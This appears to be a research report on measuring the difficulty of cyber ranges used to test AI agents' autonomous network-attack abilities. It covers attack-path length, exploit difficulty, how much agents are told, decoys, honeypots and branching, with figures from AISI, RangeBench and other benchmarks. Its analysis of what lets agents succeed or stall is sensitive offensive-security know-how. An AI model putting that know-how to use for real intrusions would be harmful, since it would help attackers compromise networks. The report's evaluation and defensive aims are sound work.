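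AISI has kept testing new models on The Last Ones, usually with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per run. The figures below come from AISI's April tests and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

| Agent | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
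|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi-K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, mid-2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2, so Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rank in the same order here as on RangeBench's three hops. This is weak evidence that short generated ranges can stand in for long handmade ones, but three agents is a very small sample.

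Progress depended heavily on the token budget. In the April tests, models completed more steps as AISI raised the budget, up to the limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. There is less evidence at high budgets. For three of the older models, AISI had 15 runs at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million, and it stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million.

A larger budget lets an agent retry failed steps, which helps most on long paths. Suppose a path has 32 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. With three attempts per step, an agent completes a given step 93.6% of the time and the whole path 12% of the time. With five attempts per step, it completes the whole path 72% of the time. Real agents gain less than this if they keep repeating the same mistake. If an evaluator lengthens a path without raising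 the budget, the agent faces both more steps and fewer attempts at each.

The seven-step range, Cooling Tower, was not easier than the 32-step range, The Last Ones. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, and the newer version solved it in only 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for The Last Ones. The gap between three and six successes could easily be chance, but the independent-hop model predicts a much higher success rate on Cooling Tower. A 60% success rate over 32 equal steps means 98.4% per step, and seven such steps would succeed 89% of the time. Small samples don't explain the mismatch, because even if the true rate on The Last Ones were only 26%, about the lowest that six successes in ten allow, the model would predict 75% on Cooling Tower.

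AISI notes that the April version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, so the industrial equipment doesn't seem to explain the first failure. A few of Cooling Tower's seven steps are apparently much harder than a typical step in The Last Ones, or each involves much more work.

The steps in The Last Ones also vary in difficulty. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a path that starts with reconnaissance and web attacks and later requires reverse engineering and compromising a software build system, with later checkpoints needing longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The April results for Mythos Preview fit this description. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in ten runs, so the seven failed runs reached about step 18 on average. If every step had carried the same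 risk of failure, they would have reached about step 12. The failures therefore seem to come late, though seven runs are too few to be sure and some may have run out of tokens. On RangeBench, however, the largest losses come at the first hop.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI says these trajectories can't show whether a model stalls because one step is beyond its skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The RangeBench results have the same ambiguity. If most runs stopped at exactly the same step, a hard step would be the better explanation, since an agent that loses track would presumably do so at different points in different runs. But the results are averaged over ten runs, so they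 can't show whether the runs stopped at the same step.

Human working time, which Ord's model uses instead of steps, also has problems as a measure of length. If a model finishes the 20-hour Last Ones 60% of the time and has a constant risk of failure per human hour, it should complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours between 74% and 82% of the time. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's single-skill tasks in that range on every attempt, with a fortieth of the token budget. Six tasks is a small sample, but an hour spent crossing a network seems to be harder for the model than an hour spent on one self-contained problem. AISI calls human time an inexact predictor because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

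### When a hop count predicts success

Hop count should measure difficulty best within a single generator. If every hop draws on the same pool of exploits, the agent and its instructions stay fixed, and the budget grows with the path, each added hop should increase difficulty by a fairly regular amount. RangeBench gives some support for this, since Kimi-K3 lost about 13% of its remaining runs at each of the two hops after entry. Evaluators still need to measure success at several depths, because results at the first hop alone predicted results at the third poorly.

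A generator also has to avoid changing the exploits when it changes the path length, because one hard hop can lower the success rate more than many easy ones. An agent that completes four hops 98% of the time each and a fifth 40% of the time finishes that five-hop path in 37% of runs, while it finishes a path of twenty 98% hops in 67%. If a designer's long paths happen to contain more of the difficult exploits, their effect will look like an effect of path length. The designer can avoid most of this problem by adding hops to the short path and keeping its original exploits.

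Step counts are of very little use for comparing ranges from different designers, because a designer can turn seven steps into fourteen by placing more checkpoints along the same attack. Some obstacles also make a range harder without adding hops. Liu and colleagues found that agents often missed hidden parts of web applications, which can end an attack before it leaves the first machine. A step count also requires a route planned in advance. AISI planted no such route in Zero Energy, so that range has no intended steps to count.

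## Exploits, dependencies and the information given to the agent

Every range in RangeBench has a three-hop attack path, but a range's difficulty also depends on what the agent is told. Kimi-K3 finished 56% of the ranges when Jiang and colleagues told it which vulnerabilities to attack, and 15% of the same ranges when they gave it only an address and a goal. A hop count also leaves out how hard each exploit is and what the agent has to bring from one hop to the next.

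### How hard each exploit is

Two public scores might be used to rate exploits before any agent has tried them, but neither directly measures the effort an attack takes. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity, combining how an attacker reaches it, how complex the attack is and how much damage it does. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days.

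*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) tested CVSS and EPSS scores on 603 known vulnerabilities. The FORGE system builds a small web application around each vulnerable software package, an agent attacks it, and a second model grades how far the attack got. The rank correlation between this grade and the score was 0.02 for CVSS and 0.06 for EPSS, and neither differed significantly from zero. The agent exploited 68.6% of the vulnerabilities in the lowest EPSS band and 62.5% of those in the highest.

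This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems. FORGE failed to produce a working application for 179 of the 603 vulnerabilities, and Shaikh counts those as failures. The agent exploited 409 of the other 424, or 96.5%. The overall success rate of 68% mostly reflects whether FORGE could build the application, which depended heavily on the programming language. Builds failed for 74% of the Rust vulnerabilities and 6% of the PHP ones, a difference no severity score should be expected to predict. Only 15 attacks failed on the working applications, which left very little variation in difficulty for the scores to predict. Shaikh tested the overall CVSS score rather than its complexity component, which might predict difficulty better alone.

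*CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 web vulnerabilities, all rated "critical" in severity. The best agent exploited only 25% of them, even with a description of each one and up to five attempts. A designer who chose the vulnerability for every hop from this list would get hops with the same severity rating but very different difficulty.

Technical features of a vulnerability are more informative. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and asked it to trigger each one in the unpatched version. It triggered 56. The success rate was 29% for race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap with the right timing, and 64% for everything else. Among the others, the agent triggered 13 of 15 in which the kernel reads or writes beyond the end of a block of memory, but 36 of 60 in which the kernel misuses memory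 it has already released. The affected part of the kernel made no significant difference to the success rate.

Repeated runs suggest that these differences in difficulty are fairly stable. In a second round, the agent triggered 52 vulnerabilities. It triggered 45 in both rounds and 37 in neither. If all the vulnerabilities had been equally hard, it would have triggered about 29 in both rounds and about 21 in neither. Further attempts on the 37 produced only one success.

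Difficulty also depends on what the exploit has to achieve. Pu and colleagues counted a crash as success, but an intruder who wants to move on usually needs control of the machine. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide a single exploit into 16 graded stages, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker chooses, and they say the hard part comes after the crash. In Shaikh's results, success also fell as the goal became more demanding. The agent triggered 96.5% of the vulnerabilities for which FORGE built an application, caused serious harm such as data theft with 77%, and fully compromised the application with 8%. The last figure is low partly because the grading ruled out full compromise for certain types of vulnerability, but the rate was still only 10.5% for the rest. Two hops that use the same vulnerability could therefore differ greatly in difficulty if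 one requires only a single file and the other requires full control.

Human results may predict difficulty better than severity scores do. According to *PACEbench* (2025), agents succeeded less often on vulnerabilities that fewer people had managed to exploit. Recruiting people to try hundreds of vulnerabilities would be expensive, and it would be cheaper to run an agent on each vulnerable machine separately before combining the machines. RangeBench could also help check these estimates, because each of its 213 exploits appears in about four different chains on average.

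### Known vulnerabilities, configuration mistakes and undiscovered flaws

An attacker can often complete a hop without a published vulnerability. Using a configuration mistake, such as a password left in a shared file, may not require any exploit code, but the agent has to notice the mistake. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) describes several near misses in which agents retrieved a file but overlooked the hint about credentials inside it, or listed user accounts without noticing that some descriptions contained passwords. A structural measure might count such a hop as trivial because it requires little technical work.

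RangeBench consists entirely of published vulnerabilities, while human attackers use a wider mix of techniques. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares four attack scenarios from CIDeX 2025, a large cyber defence exercise. Experts wrote two of them, and the AEGIS system generated the other two. One expert scenario used ten techniques and no published vulnerabilities, and the other combined two published vulnerabilities with 14 other techniques. The generated scenarios each used two or three published vulnerabilities and four or five other techniques. Four scenarios are too few to show what is typical, but a generator that draws only on a vulnerability catalogue leaves out a substantial part of what intruders do.

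An agent that isn't told about a flaw has to search for it, which makes the task harder. When *CVE-Bench* withheld the descriptions of its 40 vulnerabilities, the best success rate fell from 25% to 13%. The search gets harder when the flaw is deep inside an application. Liu and colleagues counted how many interactions, such as logging in or opening a page, separated each web vulnerability from the starting page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of those two interactions away and 11% of those six away. Moving a flaw deeper into an application could therefore make a hop much harder without changing the flaw or the number of hops.

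### What each hop must supply

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependency between hops. A capability dependency is something an exploit needs from earlier hops, such as a credential or a position inside the right network. A runtime dependency concerns whether the attack still works when launched from the compromised machine, which may lack a tool the exploit needs. Each exploit works in isolation, so the problem appears only when the generator combines the machines.

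An attacker can satisfy some dependencies with extra work. The range is then solvable but harder, and the hop count stays the same.

The failures of RangeFactory's validating agent give some idea of how common this extra work is. The agent had the recorded steps, but its first attempt still failed on 101 of the fully checked ranges that started up correctly. A diagnosis agent attributed 77 of these failures to how the validating agent carried out the attack and 24 to conflicts between the components. This split is approximate because it relies on a model's judgement, but it suggests that adapting a working exploit to a new network is often difficult even with the recorded steps, which the agents that take the benchmark don't get.

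A hop can also give an agent less useful access than its description suggests. Tung and colleagues ran OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, on the exercise network three times. It broke into a first machine each time, which an attack graph would record as a completed hop, but its connection failed eight times in total. OpenHands responded by repeating the exploit and exploring again, without setting up a more stable connection, and it never reached a second machine.

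Agents can also miss a capability dependency. On one path in Liu and colleagues' AgentCyberRange, the attacker has to take over a company's wiki server, search it for credentials that open a code repository, read the source code there and find a new flaw in another application. Agents took over the server, but nothing on it indicated that they still needed something from it. They didn't search it systematically, so they never obtained the credentials. None of the six agents solved the task when they knew only the entry point, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing.

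The failure was different in another range, where GPT-5.5 recovered an administrator's credentials from one machine and used them on the next, but later stalled because it didn't obtain the credentials for the final service.

A failed credential hop can mean that the agent never found the credential, or that it found the credential but later failed to use it. A designer can target the first failure by hiding the credential better, and the second by putting more work between finding and using it. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. Their agents had to find a generated value, complete 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs, including the five with 20 intervening actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in ten of its 15 runs, nine times before it had seen the value.

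In a larger study with a gap of eight actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 97.6% of the runs in which it saw the value. It saw the value in 95.4% of runs when given a short hint about which services used which protocol, compared with 65.5% when given a neutral message of the same length. For this model, hiding the value would have affected success far more than lengthening the gap. The same hint made the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to find the value, and many more of its failures came after it had found the value.

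In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) classified 200 failed runs from five penetration-testing systems. In 18%, the agent lost track of information it had already found, such as credentials, and in another 12% it completed separate stages but failed to connect them into one attack. On web challenges that typically took one to three steps, better tools could fix 68% of the failures. On a five-machine network that took five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted with better tools.

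These findings can be reconciled with Shao and colleagues' results. The longest gap Shao and colleagues tested was 20 actions, while an attack on a large network can involve hundreds, many of them irrelevant to the solution. Deng and colleagues' two settings also differed in much more than the number of steps. A more direct test would be to move a credential earlier or later on the same attack path and leave every exploit unchanged.

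### How much the agent is told

RangeBench tests each agent on the same ranges at three levels of information. The lowest level gives the agent the entry address and the goal. The next adds a map of the network, and the highest also identifies the services to attack and each vulnerability, and provides the required credentials. No level includes exploit code or instructions.

| Agent | Address and goal | With network map | With services, vulnerabilities and credentials |
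|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map added 2 to 5 percentage points, and the final package added 17 to 36. These differences are large enough to reverse the ranking of the agents. Kimi-K3, the strongest of the four, did slightly worse with only a map than GPT-5.6-Luna, the weakest, did with full information. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluator told the agent. CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce software vulnerabilities, has four difficulty levels that differ only in the information the agent receives, according to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026).

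The map helped little because it shows where the machines are, but not which ones are vulnerable or how to attack them. The agent already has the entry address without the map, and many runs fail at that entry point. In the recorded runs of Kimi-K3, 53.7% reached no objective without the map, 47.5% with it, and 26.3% with full information.

The map helped little after the first hop. Among the runs that got that far, the share that finished rose from 33% to 38% with the map and to 76% with full information. An agent can draw much of the map itself by scanning from the machines it takes over, so having one at the start probably saves time more than it reveals anything new.

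In AgentCyberRange, likewise, network maps gave several agents little help, while details of specific weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. In the benchmark's separate web tasks, telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised success by as much as 21.8 points. The useful information seems to be where the weaknesses are, which an ordinary network map doesn't show.

RangeBench can't show which part of its final package helped most. Naming the services reduces the search for a target, and identifying the vulnerability saves the agent from diagnosing it. Supplying the credentials means the agent doesn't have to find a password, which is the kind of task the agents failed at on the wiki server. The effects may also depend on each other, because knowing about a vulnerability is much less useful if the agent doesn't know which machine has it.

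An evaluator could separate these effects by testing all eight combinations of the three aids on the same ranges. In *CVE-Bench*, vulnerability descriptions alone nearly doubled the best success rate, which suggests that identifying the vulnerability matters a good deal. But that benchmark used single web applications, and the agents date from 2025.

### Familiarity with public vulnerabilities

Naming a vulnerability may also prompt a model to recall explanations or exploit code from its training data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the improvement at the highest information level. Their exploits use vulnerabilities disclosed between 2010 and 2026, so many of them probably appeared in the models' training data.

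Recalling published exploits is a legitimate part of an agent's ability to attack outdated software, since real attackers use them too. But a score that relies on recall is misleading if an evaluator treats it as evidence that the agent could work out an attack on an unfamiliar system.

Pu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing vulnerabilities patched before and after their model's training data ended. The agent succeeded on 58.6% of the 58 older vulnerabilities and 52.4% of the 42 newer ones. The two groups had similar shares of race conditions and of the main types of memory error. The difference in success rates wasn't statistically significant, but the groups were small enough that the data are also compatible with an advantage of about 25 percentage points for the older vulnerabilities. The agent had the patch in every case, which probably made recall less useful. RangeBench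 agents receive no patch, so they may depend more on recall.

Agents can find some flaws without having read about them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unknown vulnerability in ComfyUI, a widely used program for AI image generation. But one discovery doesn't show how much of a benchmark score comes from memory.

RangeBench could better estimate the effect of recall by comparing first-hop success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, with and without giving the agent their names. If recall matters, naming the vulnerability should help more with the older ones. Comparing the improvements rather than the success rates would also account for the possibility that older vulnerabilities are easier. The current information levels don't allow this comparison because they add the names together with the services and credentials.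 RangeBench could also plant new flaws, as Liu and colleagues did for 36 of their 110 web vulnerabilities, since a model can't recall the details of a flaw that didn't exist when it was trained.

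## Network size, decoy hosts and branching

An agent that doesn't know which machine is vulnerable has to search for it, and every extra machine is another place to look. A designer can therefore try to make a range harder by adding machines without changing the attack path. Whether this works depends on what the extra machines do, but benchmarks often count very different machines together.

In the ten-machine network, the three ordinary workstations are background hosts, which an agent can scan and leave. If one of them had a real flaw but gave no further access, it would be a dead end, and the agent could waste a whole exploit on it. The fake payroll archive is a decoy. The administrator's workstation is also off the three-hop path, but it is part of a second route to the database, so adding it makes the network bigger and gives the agent another way to win.

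Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, give a formula for what a decoy costs an agent. They planted decoys in source code, but the formula works equally well for machines. If C is the effort the agent spends on an item, then

expected C = P(agent investigates) × (average C when it investigates).

A background host takes little effort on average because it is usually easy to dismiss. A dead end takes as much effort as a real exploit. A good decoy is more likely to be investigated, and investigating it takes more effort. An alternative route also takes effort, but it can lead to the target.

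### Larger networks on RangeBench

RangeBench's matched variants measure the effect of adding background hosts alone.

| Agent | 7 machines | 12 | 31 | 50 | Median tool calls, smallest to largest | Median minutes, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 104 to 177 | 33 to 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 110 to 189 | 34 to 60 |
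| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 114 to 198 | 36 to 64 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 70 to 106 | 19 to 35 |

Success fell by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points between the smallest and largest networks. The agents' workload grew much more, with median tool calls rising by 51% to 74% and median time by 71% to 84%. The agents seem to have taken a quick look at most of the added machines, although they knew which services to attack and could have ignored all of them. The 43 extra machines added between 36 and 84 tool calls, or at most about two per machine.

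Each agent lost a little over 3 points when the network grew from 7 to 12 machines, and a little over 3 more when it grew from 12 to 31, although the second step added almost four times as many machines. Tool calls followed a similar pattern. A few background hosts may be enough to make an agent start checking its surroundings, after which each further host has less effect. The mix of background services also changed between sizes, which could have affected the results if some of them looked like the target. The figures don't support a fixed penalty per machine, and they provide little evidence about a network of 500.

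Jiang and colleagues report very wide margins of error for these drops. For Kimi-K3, the range runs from a loss of 26.6 points to a gain of 5.4, and the ranges for the other three agents also include zero. Their method is deliberately cautious because it assumes almost nothing about the data. A more standard calculation, which treats the smallest and largest networks as separate samples of 287 runs, gives margins of 7 to 8 points, and the resulting ranges exclude zero for every agent.

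The published rates are also slightly inconsistent. Each size has the same number of ranges, so an agent's overall success rate should equal the average of its four rates. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the average is 24.1% but the reported overall rate is 23.5%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average is 35.8% and the reported rate is 36.2%. The drops in success rate from each size to the next are also surprisingly even. All twelve are between 3.2 and 3.7 points, when chance alone would normally make them vary by a point or two. It is very plausible that larger networks are harder, but someone should replicate the exact figures before building a difficulty scale on them.

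### How much of the loss is the time limit?

In the largest networks, GLM-5.2's median run lasted about an hour, which is RangeBench's time limit, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lasted slightly longer. (Recorded times can exceed the limit because they include delays that don't count towards it.) Many of these runs must have ended because time ran out. The limit therefore probably causes some of the effect of network size on these two agents, and a two-hour limit might remove that part.

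GPT-5.6-Luna doesn't fit this explanation. Its median run in the largest networks took only 35 minutes, yet it lost about as many points as the others. It also lost the largest share of its successes, about a third, compared with a sixth for Kimi-K3. The extra machines must have lowered its success rate in some other way, unless the successes it lost were mostly in unusually long runs. Perhaps it stopped after more fruitless probing, or attacked the wrong machine.

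The recorded runs could help explain the extra failures in large networks. If most of those runs hit the time limit, size mainly makes runs take longer. A longer limit wouldn't help much if most of them stopped early or went after the wrong target. To measure the effect of size separately from that of the time limit, a designer could also raise the limit as the network grows, for instance by adding enough time for two tool calls per extra machine.

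The effect may also be larger for agents that know less. In *Perry* (2025), Singer, Saquib and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested decoys against scripted attackers, which follow fixed rules. In a copy of the network from the 2017 Equifax breach, one set of decoys delayed an attacker without inside knowledge by 49%, compared with about 2.5% for an attacker that knew the layout. RangeBench's agents also attempted every range with only an address and a goal, so Jiang and colleagues already have the runs needed to compare network sizes for agents given that little information. Success rates in those runs were low, at 15.4% for Kimi-K3, so a ten-point drop would eliminate most of the successes.

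### Eight ranges with 113 "decoys"

AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2026, is closer to a real company network than RangeBench is. Its eight ranges contain 156 machines in total, and each range has three to seven network segments. The ranges include wikis, code repositories and databases, and some also have antivirus software, honeypots or a simulated defender. An agent gets 500 steps and two hours to take over as many machines as it can, and it earns credit for each one.

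Given only the entry point, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks over three attempts. The other five agents completed between 5.7% (Kimi-2.6) and 15.0% (Claude Opus 4.7, not counting 12 runs that ended in refusals). Results varied widely between attempts. If a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded, GPT-5.5's rate rises to 43.9%.

Liu and colleagues list 43 of the machines as part of an attack chain and the other 113 as decoys. They count supporting services as decoys, so many of the 113 are what this report calls background hosts. Agents are also warned in the instructions not to spend equal effort on hardened or decoy entry points, guidance that an attacker in a real network wouldn't have.

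Even with the warning, agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, and they repeatedly set off honeypots. Liu and colleagues base the first finding on representative failed runs rather than a count, so it doesn't show how many more runs would have succeeded without those machines. Agents can also be selective. In one range, GPT-5.5 examined the exposed services, discarded several unproductive ones and then compromised machines in three successive segments.

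Comparing success rates across the eight ranges would be nearly useless for measuring the effect of decoys. Seven of the ranges have five or six machines on the attack chain, and the number of decoys varies only from 10 to 17. Ranges with more decoys also tend to have more network segments, with a correlation of 0.85 across the eight, so the two effects would be almost impossible to separate. The range with the fewest decoys requires the widest variety of techniques and contains a wiki-to-repository path that no agent completed. It could easily have a low success rate for those reasons, which would make decoys appear to help the attacker.

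Decoy placement can also create a misleading pattern. In a simulated network described in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025), the number of successful exploits went up and down as the number of decoys increased. Splitting the results by network segment removed most of this irregularity. Attacks in the user segment mostly met no decoys, while attacks in the enterprise segment always met at least one, so the number of decoys partly reflected where the attack took place.

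### Controlled tests of decoys

Before language-model agents, researchers tested decoys on scripted attackers. Reti, Elzer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation*, put up to ten honeypots into simulated networks of 10 and 50 ordinary machines. In the smaller network, two honeypots cut the success rate of their most capable attacker from 77% to 34%.

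Most of that effect comes from the simulation's rule that an attacker lost as soon as it exploited a honeypot. The network had three target machines. If an attacker takes machines in random order, it has a 3 in 5 chance of reaching one target before it touches either of two honeypots, and a 1 in 10 chance of reaching all three. The number of ordinary machines makes no difference to these odds. In the simulation, two honeypots left the attacker with 67% of its original successes when it needed one target and 12% when it needed all three, close to the 60% and 10% expected from random choice. A language-model agent chooses machines less randomly, and in many ranges it can touch a decoy and carry on.

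Singer and colleagues ran an early test with such an agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of thirty runs with them. If decoys made no difference, both successes would occur in the ten decoy-free runs about 6% of the time, so the success rates are only suggestive. More convincing evidence is that the agent spent 88% to 92% of its commands on decoys when they were present.

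Newer agents are often harder to distract. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight attack agents, each with two models, on a web application with one vulnerable page and one decoy page. The agents succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a decoy, 44 with a decoy that always gave the same response, and 38 (79%) with one that adapted its responses to the attack.

These totals combine very different results from individual agents. With the fixed decoy, PentestGPT's successes fell from five of six to two of six, while the other seven agents did no worse as a group. With the adaptive decoy, two agents running the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from five successes in six runs to none. Claude Code succeeded in every run. Adding such a decoy to a range would therefore make it much harder for some agents and no harder for others.

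### When something other than the decoy does the work

Some experiments show much larger effects, but they change more than the decoys. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small language model a web service with a leaked access key, and the model exported the protected records in all 20 sessions. In a second version Ghifiardi removed the leak, and in a third he replaced the real key with a fake one that got its user blocked. The model failed in all 20 sessions of both versions. Removing the real key was enough to make the model fail, so comparing only the first and third versions would wrongly attribute the whole effect to the decoy.

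The agent used the fake key in 19 of the 20 sessions. In an earlier exploratory test, Ghifiardi left the real leak in place and put decoys beside it. A different small model ignored every decoy and took the real key, though he ran each setup only once. That model had no reason to explore once it had found something that worked. In a generated range, a decoy on the way to the next hop will probably distract an agent more than one off that path. A generator should therefore record where each decoy is as well as how many there are.

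*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest reductions in successful attacks. A language model read each application's code and planned fake pages and credentials for it. Once a visitor touched one of these, or attacked where the plan expected an attack, a router silently sent all the visitor's later requests to a copy of the application. On the 40 vulnerabilities of CVE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application 26 times without this defence and 5 times with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, compromised it 20 times without the defence and never with it. On a new set of tasks, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 of 20 to none.

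The defence detected ARTEX and redirected it to a harmless copy of the application, where it still completed an exploit in about half of its runs. Without the defence, ARTEX succeeded on 35 of 60 tasks, so the defence probably didn't make the exploits much harder to carry out, though one run per task is too few to be sure. Scoring only exploits of the real application would badly understate ARTEX's ability, so ranges that redirect attackers also need to score exploits of the copy.

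### What makes a decoy expensive

Convincing decoys keep an agent busy much longer than unconvincing ones. *Honeyval* (2026) compares fake web services that follow fixed rules with ones run by language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent an average of 19 interactions on the rule-based service and 46 to 74 on those run by language models. Gemini 3 Flash spent 12 and 57 to 93. RangeBench's agents needed roughly two tool calls or fewer for each background host. Interactions and tool calls aren't quite the same unit, but one convincing decoy could plausibly use up as much of an agent's budget as 20 or more background hosts. A generator setting that only counts extra machines would count a convincing decoy the same as a background host.

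Zhang and colleagues show that this effort reduces the number of real flaws an agent finds. In 300 runs on open-source software, an agent suspected an average of 32 flaws, started checking 24 and abandoned most of those checks. Checking a suspicion took about 11 times as long as forming it. The researchers then added harmless code that looked vulnerable and was very hard to rule out. With unchanged budgets, five models found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws and spent 31% to 52% of their output on the decoys.

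When Zhang and colleagues told an agent that decoys might be present, it changed its search but still found 37% fewer real flaws than an agent with the same warning and no decoys. Agents built to expect honeypots on a network did much better in *Rouxii* (2026), where they correctly identified 97% of the honeypots. This is probably because some decoys are easier to check than others. A fake service may be recognisable after a few requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues' decoys depended on mathematical conditions that are extremely hard to resolve without a secret key. A decoy that agents can recognise easily soon becomes just another background host, so a range that relies on one may get easier as agents learn its signs.

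### Branching can help or hurt

Decoys and background hosts never lead to the target. Branching is harder to predict because some of the added options do. If an agent completes each hop 80% of the time, it completes a four-hop route 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If it has a second, independent route of the same length, and time to try both, it fails only when both routes fail. With r such routes of L hops each, its chance is

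P = 1 − (1 − pᴸ)ʳ,

which gives 65% for two routes.

The benefit depends on where the routes separate, and dead ends pull the other way.

| Layout, with each hop succeeding 80% of the time | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| One route, with a dead end beside each hop and time for six attempts | 28% |
| One route | 41% |
| Two routes that share their first two hops | 56% |
| Two separate routes | 65% |
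| Two usable options at every hop | 85% |

The shortest path is four hops long in all five layouts, so they are equally difficult by the simplest structural measure. The last two layouts also contain the same number of exploits, but they differ in difficulty because an agent with two options at every hop can recover from a failure at that hop, while an agent on two separate routes has to start again.

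In the layout with dead ends, the agent can't tell which option at each hop is real, and each dead end uses up one attempt. The four real hops take four of the six attempts, which leaves two for dead ends. If the agent has a 50% chance of picking the wrong option first at each hop, it stays within that limit in 11 of 16 cases, or 69%, which lowers its chance of success from 41% to 28%. With eight attempts, the dead ends would make no difference.

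A tight budget also reduces the benefit of extra routes. With six attempts, an agent has enough attempts left for a second separate route only if the first fails within two hops, so its chance of success falls from 65% to 56%. With four attempts, the second route doesn't help.

The calculation for two routes also assumes that they fail independently, but real routes often won't. If an agent tends to overlook passwords in documents, and both routes depend on such a password, it will probably fail on both. At the extreme, if the routes always fail together, adding the second leaves the chance of success at 41%. Alternative routes meant to make a range easier should therefore use different kinds of exploit.

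A single "branching" setting could easily mix these effects. Suppose a generator gives each machine more outgoing connections, some leading to the target and others to dead ends. The extra routes might offset the dead ends, so that the success rate barely changes and an evaluator wrongly concludes that branching doesn't matter. The topology density setting in NASimJax has this problem because it both adds routes and brings more machines within reach.

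Although Jiang and colleagues' format can describe attack paths that branch and merge, the paths planned for RangeBench are all linear, so it can't help separate the effects.

Singer and colleagues come closer to a comparison by testing attackers on two 25-machine networks. In the chain network, each machine holds credentials for another. In the star network, all the machines are in one segment and the attacker can exploit any of them directly. A scripted depth-first attacker achieved all its goals in both. Another attacker, Darkside, achieved 100% of its goals in the chain but only 33% in the star, where it had more options. When they added ten honeypots and 50 fake credentials, Darkside's success rate fell to zero in the chain and barely changed in the star, while the depth-first attacker still achieved all its goals in both. The effect of layout depends on how the attacker searches. But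 the networks also differ in whether the attacker needs credentials or exploits, so this isn't a test of branching alone, and each result is an average of only three trials.

Scenarios with branching decisions already exist, for example in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, but isolating the effect of branching requires matched variants. An evaluator could make four variants of one RangeBench chain, each with one added machine: a background host, an exploitable dead end, a decoy, or part of a second working route. All four would have the same number of machines, the same original path and the same budget. If success rose with the second route and fell with the dead end, the generator would need separate settings for them. RangeFactory's library of tested exploits could supply most of the parts, although each new route would need its own validation run.

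## Detection and active defenders

Background hosts, decoys and dead ends lead an agent to take extra actions. These use up time and tokens in any range, and in a monitored range each one also gives the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion. Whether that makes the range harder depends on what happens after an alert.

The monitor in the ten-machine network only writes to a log. An agent could set off alerts all the way to the database and still succeed, so adding more monitors wouldn't change its success rate. Alerts can change the success rate only if they have consequences. An automatic block might cut the connection between the two segments after a suspicious login. An alert might end the run as a failure. A human or AI defender might respond to alerts by changing passwords or isolating machines.

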